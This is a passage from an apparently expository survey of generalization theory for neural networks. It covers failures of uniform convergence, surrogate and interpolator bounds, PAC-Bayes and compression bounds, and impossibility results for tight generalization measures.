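- $S'$ belongs to $\mathcal S$, except with probability $\delta$, because it has the same distribution as $S$.
- The classifier learned from $S$ has a small true error, except with probability $\delta$.
- This classifier gets all of $S'$ wrong, except with probability $\delta$.

If $\delta<\frac14$, some sample satisfies all four conditions. The bound then has to cover a classifier with a true error of 0.006 and an empirical error of 1, so it is at least 0.994. More generally, Nagarajan and Kolter show that for any chosen $\epsilon$, the true error is at most $\epsilon$ and the tightest uniform bound is at least $1-\epsilon$ once $d$ exceeds constant multiples of both $n\log(n/\delta)$ and $n\log(1/\epsilon)$.

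The choice of $\mathcal S$ cannot help, because each classifier has a different bad sample and the excluded set is the same for all classifiers. Breaking up every pair of $S$ and $S'$ would require excluding at least one sample from each pair, which removes at least half of the total probability.

The weight-norm bound fails, as expected. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$ and the inputs have length 5.7, so at margin 36 the complexity term for linear predictors is 1.9 at every sample size.

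### Which bounds fail

The argument concerns two-sided bounds. The large gap comes from an empirical risk of 1 and a small population risk, the reverse of overfitting. Once a few more samples are left out, no member of the restricted class has a true error much above 0.6%, so population risk cannot exceed empirical risk by more than that. But a proof that starts from this limit on true error assumes what it was meant to show.

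Standard methods bound the gap between training and expected loss in both directions, whichever is larger. They use the Rademacher complexity $R_n$, which stays the same when every loss changes sign. For the restricted class with $\delta=0.01$ and 60,000 examples, nearly every sample has some classifier in the class that misclassifies all of it, so by symmetrisation $2R_n$ is at least 0.97. Letting the bound vary from one trained network to the next does not help, because each classifier fails on its own flipped sample. Nagarajan and Kolter also consider PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to the average risk of randomly perturbed networks. They prove similar lower limits for the usual ways of converting these into bounds on a single network, about 0.22 in one version.

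The failure also depends on the problem growing with the sample size $n$. Each $n$ has its own distribution, with more noise coordinates than examples and a signal that gets fainter as $n$ grows. If the number of coordinates is fixed, linear classifiers have finite VC dimension, so $Z_n$ tends to zero.

In this example, the classifier gets practically all of the flipped sample right well before $n$ reaches $d$. If the distribution made for 60,000 examples is kept and the training set grows to 960,000, the signal adds 64 to the margin instead of 4. The memorised term still subtracts 32, so the margin on the flipped sample is $32\pm6.4$.

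The example is also consistent with the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. Learnability in that theorem requires success on every distribution, whereas in the example one algorithm succeeds on one distribution for each $n$.

In a second example, the uniform bound fails with only order $\log n$ noise coordinates, so the failure does not require a large number of inputs. The network has infinitely many hidden units with exponential activations and fixed random weights. Each training example $(x,y)$ adds $y\,e^{\|(x+x')/2\|^2}$ to the output at every point $x'$, so the training examples near $x'$ dominate the output there. The classifier has a small true error, but it misclassifies every example in a copy of the training sample that has the signals and labels reversed and the noise unchanged.

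### Two spheres

The linear example is an exact calculation about an artificial learner, so Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether ordinary training behaves the same way. Their inputs had 1,000 coordinates and were spread evenly over two spheres around the origin, of radius 1 and 1.1. Each input was labelled by the sphere it lay on. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, which is about 100 million weights. They trained it by gradient descent, using 64 examples per step, until 99% of the training inputs had a margin of at least 10.

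As the sample grew from 4,096 to 65,536 examples, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. Every training input was then moved radially onto the other sphere and its label changed to match. The new sample has the same distribution as the old one, but the networks misclassified all of it, even at the largest sample size. In plane sections through training inputs, the decision boundary bulges around each input far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. In sections through random test inputs, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres.

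With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the moved sample perfectly, so the experiment no longer gives a lower limit on the bound. The effect also weakens when $n$ is large relative to the width or the number of inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that the boundary may still bulge when the gap is wide, and that one could place two closer spheres inside the bulges. A bound that must hold for all distributions of this kind would then still fail, but a bound for the actual distribution might not.

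Nobody has such a sample for MNIST. The argument requires a transformation that maps typical training sets to equally typical ones that the trained network misclassifies, and digits have no obvious symmetry to use. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore only conjecture that deep networks in general learn decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale and irregular close to the training data.

### Replacing the trained network with a surrogate

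Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample and propose to apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. For any surrogate $g$,

$$r(\hat f)-\hat r_n(\hat f)=\big[r(\hat f)-r(g)\big]+\big[r(g)-\hat r_n(g)\big]+\big[\hat r_n(g)-\hat r_n(\hat f)\big].$$

Only the middle bracket needs a uniform bound, and only over the class of possible surrogates. The surrogate may fit the training data worse than $\hat f$, as long as its class is simple. Because the problems grow with $n$, the paper also defines a version of uniform convergence for sequences of problems, which requires the expected uniform deviation of the $n$-th problem to tend to zero.

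In the linear example above, the natural surrogate is the classifier without its noise weights. It makes no errors on any sample, and its class uses only the few signal coordinates. The first bracket, 0.6%, then has to be calculated directly from how the noise weights act on new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated this and objected that a bound for the modified classifier does not fully explain the original one. The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ over whether uniform convergence has explained the result if another argument supplies part of it.

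Linear regression with more coordinates than examples is a less contrived case. Let $y=\langle\beta,x\rangle$ plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let the predictor be the shortest weight vector that fits all training targets exactly. Flipping the sign of the noise again gives an equally likely sample. The original predictor has a mean squared error of $4\sigma^2$ on that sample, although its population risk may be near $\sigma^2$. Negrea and colleagues prove that if a class contains the fitted predictor with probability above 2/3, its expected uniform deviation cannot stay below 1.5 times the best possible risk.

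Their surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the noise-free targets. The surrogates do converge uniformly under the conditions that Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler found in 2019 for an exact fit to be harmless. The first two brackets vanish as $n$ grows, and the third tends to $\sigma^2$ because the surrogate does not fit the noise. The population risk therefore tends to $\sigma^2$, the best possible value. An earlier version of the paper claimed that slightly weaker conditions were enough, but Negrea and colleagues withdrew the claim after Tsigler found an error.

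For problems without label noise, they give a more general way to build a surrogate, which is to forget part of the training data and average over the ways of filling it in. In their test case the inputs are strings of bits, and the learner is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs. With 100 bits and 60,000 examples, the true error is below $10^{-24}$, while the uniform deviation is almost 1. They build the surrogate by redrawing the first $k$ bits of every training input at random. Redrawing 20 bits gives a bound of 0.85 on the expected gap, and redrawing 30 gives 0.0008.

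The recipe is useless if the surrogate discards no information, because it is then the original classifier. It is also useless if the surrogate discards everything, because the middle bracket is then zero and the third equals the quantity to be bounded. For a deep network, one has to find a surrogate between these extremes and another way to compare its risks with the network's.

### Uniform convergence over predictors that fit perfectly

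Another reply is to restrict the class to predictors with zero training error on the sample at hand, as Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2020 for regression with noisy targets. The flipped sample $S'$ then causes no problem, because a classifier learned from $S'$ gets all of $S$ wrong and so is not in the class when the training sample is $S$.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for linear regression with normal inputs of covariance $\Sigma$. Up to a factor that tends to 1, every weight vector with length at most $B$ and zero training error satisfies, with high probability,

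$$r(w)\le\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

as long as $B$ is at least the length of the true weight vector. The trace may leave out a few directions with large variance. This costs a correction that is small when there are far fewer of these directions than examples.

For example, let $\sigma^2=1$, and let the target depend on one coordinate of variance 1, with weight 1. Add 100 million irrelevant coordinates with a total variance of 600. The shortest perfect fit to 60,000 examples then has length about $1+\sqrt{60{,}000/600}=11$, by a second theorem of Koehler and colleagues. The bound is $121\cdot600/60{,}000=1.21$, and the best possible risk is 1. The proved guarantee is weaker, about 2.25 at 99% confidence, because its correction factor contains a constant of up to 66.

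Constants matter more than usual in this regime. Fitting the noise requires weights with such a large norm that the bound is close to $\sigma^2$, so an extra factor of 2 would make it about $2\sigma^2$ regardless of the number of examples. For fitting noise to be harmless, the irrelevant variance must also be spread over many more than $n$ directions, and its total must be small compared with $n$ divided by the squared norm of the true weights.

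The linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter does not meet these conditions, and the norm bound still fails there when restricted to perfect fits. Reversing only the learned classifier's signal weights leaves its length unchanged. The reversed classifier has a margin of $-4+32=28$ on the training examples, so it still makes no training errors. On new inputs its margin is about $-4$, and it is wrong 99.4% of the time. Any set that includes every perfect fit of that length therefore contains both the good classifier and the reversed one.

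### Optimistic rates

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extend the result to predictors that do not fit perfectly. For linear regression with normal inputs, and ignoring lower-order terms, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$r(w)\le\Big(\sqrt{\hat r_n(w)}+R_n^\pm(\mathcal F)\Big)^2 .$$

A bound of this form is called optimistic because it gets tighter when the training error is small. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari proved one for general data in 2010, but it included a factor of $200{,}000\log^3n$, which is about 270 million for 60,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues reduce this factor to 1 for Gaussian data.

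The proof uses a comparison theorem of Yehoram Gordon to replace the $n\times d$ matrix of normal inputs with two random vectors. One has $n$ coordinates and produces a residual of length $\sqrt{n\,r(w)}$, the length for a predictor chosen without seeing the data. The other accounts for how much choosing the predictor after seeing the data can shorten the residual, which is at most $\sqrt n\,R_n^\pm$ up to smaller terms. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives the inequality. It bounds population risk from above but allows empirical risk to be large, so a sample that the predictor gets wrong does not violate it.

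The bound explains why the amount of noise a predictor fits can matter little. In the example with 600 units of irrelevant variance, a predictor of length $B$ has $R_n^\pm$ of about $0.1B$. The true weight vector has training error 1 and length 1, so the bound is $(1+0.1)^2=1.21$. A predictor that fits half the magnitude of the noise has training error 0.25 and length 6, so the bound is $(0.5+0.6)^2=1.21$. The perfect fit also gives $(0+1.1)^2=1.21$. Zhou and colleagues prove that under the conditions for harmless fitting, all the best predictors of length at most $B$, for any $B$ above the true length, approach the best possible risk together.

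The same inequality also works where perfect fitting is impossible. For least squares with half as many coordinates as examples, the training error is $\sigma^2/2$ and the population risk is $2\sigma^2$. The leading term of one version of the bound equals this risk exactly. The remaining error shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/4}$, slower than the true rate of $n^{-1/2}$, and Zhou and colleagues show that no argument based on the training error alone can give a faster rate.

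### Regularised training

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their results do not rule out a role for uniform convergence when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. For ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights, the optimistic bound with the best penalty gives a risk near $\sigma^2$ under weaker conditions than a perfect fit needs. The irrelevant variance no longer has to spread over many directions, because the predictor does not have to use those directions to fit noise.

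However, a penalty has to suit the problem, and a penalty on squared weights does not help in the linear classification example. The inputs are nearly perpendicular, so ridge regression on the labels returns nearly a multiple of $\sum_iy_ix_i$ at any penalty strength. This is essentially the original classifier, so it still fails on the flipped sample.

Limiting the sum of the absolute weights does work, at least if the signal occupies a single coordinate. A classifier that uses only this coordinate reaches margin $\gamma$ on every example with a weight of $\gamma\sqrt n/2$. Take the class of all linear classifiers whose absolute weights add up to at most that much. The random signs can then do no better than to put all the weight on one coordinate, and Massart's lemma over the 24 million coordinates and their negatives gives

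$$\frac2\gamma R_n(\mathcal F)\le\frac2{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\log(48{,}000{,}000)}\approx0.049$$

for 60,000 examples. With the tail term, a classifier in this class with zero ramp loss on the sample has a true error of at most 5.5% with 99% confidence. Memorising the noise would take about 1,400 times as much total weight, so the class excludes it.

This explains the regularised classifier, but the puzzle concerns networks that generalise without much regularisation. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that removing weight decay lowered the Inception network's test accuracy only from 86.03% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing weight decay, dropout and data augmentation together lowered it from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

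Nagarajan and Kolter list five requirements for a satisfactory bound. It should be small, reflect the effects of width and depth, apply to the trained network without modification, grow as more labels are corrupted, and fall with $n$ as fast as the test error does. No bound they knew of in 2019 met all five. Koehler and colleagues left open the extension to deep networks and to inputs that are not normally distributed. The problem is still unsolved in 2026 for networks trained in the ordinary way, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* still presents it as a puzzle that a perfect fit does no harm.

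## Bounds that differ from one trained network to the next

A bound on the uniform deviation has one error term for the whole class, which made it useless for Nagarajan and Kolter's accurate classifiers. But a bound can hold for all networks at once and still have a different error term for each. The union over norm scales already gave each group of networks its own error term, and the same idea works for single networks.

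### A union bound with unequal weights

Before seeing the data, choose a countable set of networks and give each network $f$ a weight $\pi(f)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to $f$ with failure probability $\delta\pi(f)$. The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the set satisfies

$$r(f)\le\hat r_n(f)+b\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac1{\pi(f)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

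Equal weights $1/M$ give the bound for a finite class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls $\pi$ a prior and stresses that training need not use it. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

Description lengths provide a natural choice of weights. Suppose that a code represents each network by a string of bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin and write down the results, we produce a given string of $K$ bits with probability $2^{-K}$. At most one string can come up first, so the numbers $2^{-K}$ add up to at most 1. With these weights and a loss in $[0,1]$, a network described in $K$ bits has a gap of at most

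$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For the example network at 32 bits per parameter, the bound is again a vacuous 4.05. With a description of 8,000 bits, or 0.09 bits per parameter, it is 0.215. One way to get a description this short is to train only 1,000 numbers, store each in 8 bits, and use a random matrix, fixed in advance, to turn them into the 88,701 weights. If the resulting network has a training error of 4%, its true error is at most 25.5% with 99% confidence.

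An ordinary file can begin with the entire contents of another file, so its size can't be used directly as $K$. Wilson corrects for this by replacing $K\log2$ with $C\log2+2\log C$, where $C$ is the file size in bits. For an 8,000-bit file, $C\log2$ is 5,545 and the correction adds 18.

Wilson argues that bounds of this kind remove much of the mystery about large networks, because a class that can fit noise does no harm if training ends at a network with a short description. The bound doesn't explain why training should end at such a network, and sometimes it ends elsewhere. The same weights $\pi(f)$ also limit how far empirical risk can exceed population risk, so in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example the flipped sample forces the error term to be at least 0.994. With 60,000 examples, this means no code fixed in advance can describe a typical classifier of this kind in fewer than about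 171,000 bits.

### Random networks

A code describes a network exactly, including digits that hardly affect its predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this cost by covering a random network. Let $Q$ be a distribution over networks that may depend on the data, and let $\pi$ be one fixed in advance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)$ is the average of $\log(Q(f)/\pi(f))$ over networks drawn from $Q$. For any fixed $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

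$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,r(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,\hat r_n(f)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda b^2}{8n} .$$

For the proof, write $g(f)=\lambda(r(f)-\hat r_n(f))$. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected value of $e^{g(f)}$ by $e^{\lambda^2b^2/(8n)}$ for each fixed network. The same limit holds after averaging over $\pi$, and Markov's inequality then gives $\mathbb E_{f\sim\pi}e^{g(f)}\le e^{\lambda^2b^2/(8n)}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. By Jensen's inequality,

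$$\log\mathbb E_{f\sim\pi}e^{g(f)}\ge\log\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\Big[e^{g(f)}\frac{\pi(f)}{Q(f)}\Big]\ge\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,g(f)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi),$$

and dividing by $\lambda$ finishes the argument. The best $\lambda$ turns the last two terms into $b\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. Since that $\lambda$ depends on the data, one takes a union bound over a grid of values, which costs little. If $Q$ always returns the same network, the divergence is $\log(1/\pi(f))$ and we are back at the weighted union bound.

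For example, let $\pi$ add independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to each initial weight, and let $Q$ add the same noise to each trained weight. If training moved the weights by a total distance $D$, the divergence is $D^2/(2s^2)$, whatever the number of parameters. With $D=3$ and $s=0.03$ it is 5,000, and the bound on the gap for 60,000 images is 0.20. This bound applies to the noisy networks on average, not to the trained network itself, and it is useful only if the network still classifies well after the noise is added. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) also states a version for a single draw from $Q$, in which the log-ratio for that draw replaces the divergence. In the example the log-ratio is $5{,}000\pm100$, so the bound barely changes.

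### What current bounds cover

Several recent bounds are non-vacuous for networks of practical size, but some do not cover the network that training produced. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) covers image classifiers as trained, without noise or compression. It bounds the error rate at 2.6% for a ResNet-18 on MNIST, 12.4% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and 44.6% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the bound's three terms add up to 99.3%, which is no better than guessing among 100 classes. For fully connected networks on CIFAR, the bound exceeds 95%. These networks have a test error of 44%, far better than guessing among ten classes, although the paper calls the bound's result correct on the grounds that the networks fail.

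For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *Escaping Parameter Space* reports an error bound of 13.0%, compared with 17.36% in earlier work by Mathieu Bazinet and colleagues. The network in the earlier work had a test error of 5.8%, and Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 test images would bound its error at 7.3%. Both papers' bounds are still looser than a test-set bound, but they are useful for understanding why a network generalises.

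Language models need a different approach, because even good compression of their weights takes a few bits per parameter. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a model's training instead of its weights. A student model with known initial weights generates numbered batches of candidate text from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one batch so that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. Anyone who knows the seed and the numbers of the selected batches can rerun the training and recover the student exactly. Each number takes about $\mathrm{KL}$(teacher‖student) bits, which is small when the two models' distributions are close.

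Let $T$ be the number of real training tokens, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $c=(K\log2+\text{a confidence term})/T$. The bound on the expected cross-entropy per token is the training loss plus

$$c\log V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt c ,$$

where $\Sigma$ measures the variance of the loss. It applies to smoothed predictions, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Qiu and colleagues train with 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for efficient use of computing power, and reach about 1 bit per parameter. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the two terms are then 0.38 and at least 0.26. At 4 bits per parameter they would be 1.50 and at least 0.53. A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8, so both bounds are non-vacuous, but the first is much tighter.

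The bound also tightens as models grow, because the number of bits per parameter falls. In an experiment with 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data and rose with further passes, as the complexity term grew faster than the training loss fell. The bound covers the student, not the teacher or a normally trained model. Qiu and colleagues do not produce the code, because selecting the batches would take time exponential in the divergence. Instead, they run an equivalent process that samples from the teacher directly and calculate how long the code would be.

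Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound accuracy after fine-tuning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The description length in their bound covers only the change to the base model, Qwen3.5-4B. To shorten the description, they first train a large update, then a very small one that imitates it, and round each number in the small update to one of five values. For mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, their lower bounds on accuracy are 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the measured accuracy with the small update. The penalty for generalising to new problems is 7–8% outside the database task. With 456,285 mathematics problems, that penalty corresponds to a description of roughly a kilobyte.

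The small model keeps 84–97% of the larger update's performance. Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee requires new problems to come from the training distribution. It also requires a base model that does not depend on the training problems. Some of those problems come from public collections such as MMLU, and the proof does not apply if the base model saw them in pretraining.

| Source | Network covered by the bound | Loss or score |
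|---|---|---|
| *Escaping Parameter Space* | the trained image classifier itself | error rate |
| Qiu and colleagues | a student trained on text that a teacher selects | smoothed cross-entropy per token |
| Zhu and colleagues | a base model with a small, rounded update | accuracy on checkable tasks |

### The prior mass around a trained network

With real-valued weights and a continuous prior, every single network has weight zero. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the weight of a ball around the network instead. Let $B(f,\varepsilon)$ contain all networks whose gap between population and empirical risk differs from that of $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Choose $Q$ to be the prior restricted to this ball. Its density relative to $\pi$ is $1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))$ throughout the ball, so the divergence is $\log(1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon)))$. The PAC-Bayes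 inequality bounds the average gap in the ball, and the gap of $f$ is at most $\varepsilon$ larger. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network therefore satisfies, for losses in $[0,1]$ and up to a constant factor,

$$r(f)-\hat r_n(f)\lesssim\inf_{\varepsilon}\Bigg\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac1{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}}n}\Bigg\}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(2n)/\delta)}n} .$$

Li and Xu call $\log(1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon)))$ the pointwise dimension of $f$. If the prior $\pi$ is uniform on a covering list of $N$ networks, every ball has weight at least $1/N$, and the result reduces to the covering bound. The error term is smaller for networks whose balls have more prior weight.

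Li and Xu also prove a matching lower limit, that the largest gap in the class, in either direction, is at least half the largest value of the infimum. This limit has limited value because it follows from defining distance through the unknown gaps themselves. If $\varepsilon$ is twice the largest gap, every ball contains the whole class and has weight 1, so the infimum can never exceed twice the largest gap. To get a bound that can be analysed, they use a larger distance, the root mean square difference between losses on the sample and the population together.

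### The effective dimension of each layer

The next step is to find how much prior weight lies near a trained deep network. Let $m_l$ be the number of units in layer $l$, and let $F_{l-1}$ be the matrix of outputs of layer $l-1$ on the $n$ training examples, with one column per example. For $l=1$ these are the inputs. To compare the trained weights $W$ with other weights $W'$, Li and Xu replace one layer at a time and add up the changes in the output. In each step, the layers below still have their trained weights. Let $\mu_l$ be the largest factor by which the layers above layer $l$ amplify a change in its output. Then

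$$\|F_L(W')-F_L(W)\|_F^2\le L\sum_{l=1}^L\mu_l^2\,\|(W_l'-W_l)F_{l-1}\|_F^2 .$$

A change in $W_l$ therefore matters only in directions that the features of the layer below occupy. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $L\mu_l^2F_{l-1}F_{l-1}^\top$, and let $R$ be of the order of the Frobenius norm of all the weights together. A weight change of length $R$ in direction $k$ moves the outputs by at most about $R\sqrt{\lambda_k/n}$ in root mean square. Li and Xu ignore directions where $\lambda_kR^2<n\varepsilon^2/2$. The number of remaining directions is the effective rank of the layer, and its effective dimension is

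$$d_l=\frac12\sum_{k:\,\lambda_kR^2\ge n\varepsilon^2/2}\log\frac{8R^2\lambda_k}{n\varepsilon^2} .$$

Each logarithm is the contribution to the complexity term from specifying one coordinate to the required precision. It is about 5.6 for a direction that can move the outputs by $100\,\varepsilon$.

Layer $l$ has $m_l$ units, and each needs its own coordinates, which gives a cost of $m_ld_l$. But the prior has to be fixed before anyone knows which directions the features will occupy. Li and Xu therefore average the prior over all subspaces of the $m_{l-1}$-dimensional feature space. By a new bound on coverings of the set of subspaces, this adds at most about $m_{l-1}d_l$. They call the sum over the layers the Riemannian dimension. Up to constants and logarithms, and for a suitable $\varepsilon$,

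$$r(f)-\hat r_n(f)\lesssim\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^L(m_l+m_{l-1})\,d_l} .$$

The full theorem replaces the single scale with an integral over $\varepsilon$, as in Dudley's argument. The amplification factors now appear inside logarithms. A $\mu_l$ of 1,000 therefore adds about 7 for each direction already counted and may bring more directions into the count, whereas a norm bound would grow a thousandfold.

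In the example network, $m_l+m_{l-1}$ is 884, 200 and 101 for the three layers. Even if every layer had an effective dimension of only 1, the sum would be 1,185 and the square root in the bound would be 0.14. The first layer's term is smaller than its number of weights, 78,400, only if the images occupy fewer than about 89 directions, even without the logarithms. With 700 directions the term is about 619,000, nearly eight times the number of weights, so for narrow networks the bound can be worse than counting parameters.

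### The population version and the sample version

Without further conditions on the features, Li and Xu's theorem uses the eigenvalues of $F_{l-1}F_{l-1}^\top$ plus $n$ times the expected value of the same matrix for one fresh example. The added term is needed because nearby networks must behave alike on new data as well as on the sample. It makes the eigenvalues depend on the unknown population, so nobody can compute the bound from the training set.

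A second theorem uses only the training features, but it requires that the population's features be at most a constant factor larger than the sample's in the directions counted by the effective rank. In all other directions, the population's features must stay below a constant multiple of the cutoff. This condition excludes networks whose features occupy few directions on the training images and many more on new ones. It must hold for every setting of the weights and every $\varepsilon$ at once, so it is a kind of uniform convergence for features instead of losses. Li and Xu have not verified it for deep networks and state this as an open problem. They suggest sample splitting as a possible alternative.

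The experiments use the sample version. The networks in one series are trained on MNIST and have nine hidden layers, two of width 2,048 followed by seven of a common width between 64 and 4,096. The other series consists of ResNets of increasing depth trained on CIFAR-10, which the calculation treats as fully connected. The second-to-last column below is the square root of the ratio of the Riemannian dimension to the sample size.

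| Network | Parameters | Riemannian dimension | $\sqrt{\text{dimension}/n}$ | Test error minus training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, MNIST | 6.0 million | 64 million | 33 | 0.0205 |
| Width 4,096, MNIST | 115 million | 48 million | 28 | 0.0210 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 13 | 0.0752 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 7 | 0.0576 |

The complexity falls as the networks grow, while $pL\log p$ rises from 0.9 billion to 21 billion in the first series. The gap also falls on CIFAR-10, but it shows no steady trend on MNIST. All the bounds are vacuous by a wide margin. For the ResNets, the dimension exceeds the number of parameters.

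In the widest MNIST network, the later layers have very low effective rank, for example 22 out of 4,096. The first three layers are compressed much less. Their inputs have effective ranks of 704, 2,048 and 1,009, and without the logarithms these layers contribute about 94% of the sum in the bound.

The ResNet figures need more caution. In ResNet-110, the input layer has effective rank 0. Taken literally, this means that setting all its weights to zero would change the outputs by less than $\varepsilon$. But a plain feedforward network with a zeroed input layer gives every image the same output, so $\varepsilon$ must be as large as the differences between the outputs for different classes. Li and Xu choose $\varepsilon$ separately for each network to minimise the whole bound, and their tables list the dimension but not $\varepsilon$. Part of the decline in dimension with depth may therefore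 come from a larger $\varepsilon$. They also replace the factors $\mu_l$ with products of spectral norms, which they say does not by itself guarantee a valid bound.

### Restricting the bound to the region that training visits

Another way to tailor a bound is to take the supremum only over the networks that one training run passes through. The survey by Leroux and colleagues shows that most such results have the form

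$$\sup_{f\in\text{trajectory}}\big(r(f)-\hat r_n(f)\big)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the trajectory}+I+\log(1/\delta)}n},$$

where $I$ measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the sample. The complexity can be the logarithm of a covering number. For a run of 100,000 steps this is at most $\log100{,}000=11.5$, and in the survey's version the corresponding error term is 0.039 for 60,000 images. Two finer measures take account of how the steps cluster. One is the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to a power between 0 and 1, in the shortest tree that connects all the points. The other, called magnitude, is an effective number of points. For two points at distance $t$, seen at scale $s$, it is $2/(1+e^{-st})$, which rises from 1 when they coincide to 2 when they are far apart.

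The difficulty is $I$, which in several of these bounds is the logarithm of the largest factor by which dependence between the trajectory and the sample can raise the probability of an event. In the example, $I$ can be at most about 130 if it is to contribute less than 0.1. It is generally infinite when training is deterministic and the data have a continuous distribution. Leroux and colleagues report that nobody has a usable bound on $I$ for stochastic gradient descent or Adam, the standard optimisers.

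Mario Tuci and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, replace $I$ with a stability assumption. If replacing $J$ training examples changes the loss of corresponding networks on the original and new trajectories by at most $J\beta_n$ on average, the expected largest gap is of order $\beta_n^{1/3}$, times a factor for the trajectory's complexity. With $\beta_n=1/n$, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$. For 60,000 examples and losses in $[0,1]$, the bound is at least 0.10 before multiplying by the complexity factor, and it holds only on average over samples. *Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) restricts the supremum further, to the possible updates in one training step, but it bounds the error of a gradient estimated from a fresh batch, not the gap between training and expected loss.

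### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) study formulas that estimate the true error from the training sample and the trained network alone. If the class has VC dimension $v$ and there are $n\le v/2$ training examples, every such formula is off by at least about $1/8$ for some training algorithm and some distribution that a network in the class labels perfectly.

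Suppose the inputs are uniform on $v$ points that the class shatters, the sample misses at least half of them, and training returns a network $f$ that fits the sample. If $f$ is the true labelling, its error is 0. If the true labels agree with $f$ on the sample but are random everywhere else, its error is about $1/4$ or more. The sample and the network are the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least about $1/8$ in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that this failure affects at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that they consider. The 103-layer network from the VC lower bound has as many parameters as the example network and shatters more than a million points, so 60,000 examples are far too few to avoid the failure there.

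The theorem applies to the description-length bound because that bound depends only on the sample, the network and a code fixed in advance. The bound holds for every distribution, but it is loose when the correct network has a long description. The values for image and language models are consistent with this because they concern particular trained networks on particular data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorem covers.

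A bound may also use knowledge of the training algorithm, but then the algorithm's accuracy can conflict with how well its error can be estimated. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. With fewer examples than bits, several parity functions fit the sample. An algorithm biased toward some of them has zero error when the true function is one of these. If the true function is another that fits, the algorithm errs on exactly half of all inputs, because any two parity functions differ on half of them. Both cases can produce the same sample, so an estimate of the error is off by at least $1/4$ in one of them. With 11 labels and linear functions in place of parities, two functions differ on $10/11$ of the inputs, and this minimum rises to about 0.45.

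Assumptions about the data or the algorithm can remove the obstacle. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, prove that a tight bound exists for any algorithm whose loss changes little when several training examples are removed. They also prove a limit for algorithms that choose a function from some preferred set whenever one fits the sample. For a class of VC dimension $v$ and $n\le\sqrt v/10$ training examples, there is a preferred set and a family of distributions for which any estimate of the error is off by at least $1/4$, with probability at least $1/6$. With 60,000 examples, this requires a VC dimension of at least 360 billion. It is an open question whether a similar limit holds for sample sizes between $\sqrt v$ and $v$.
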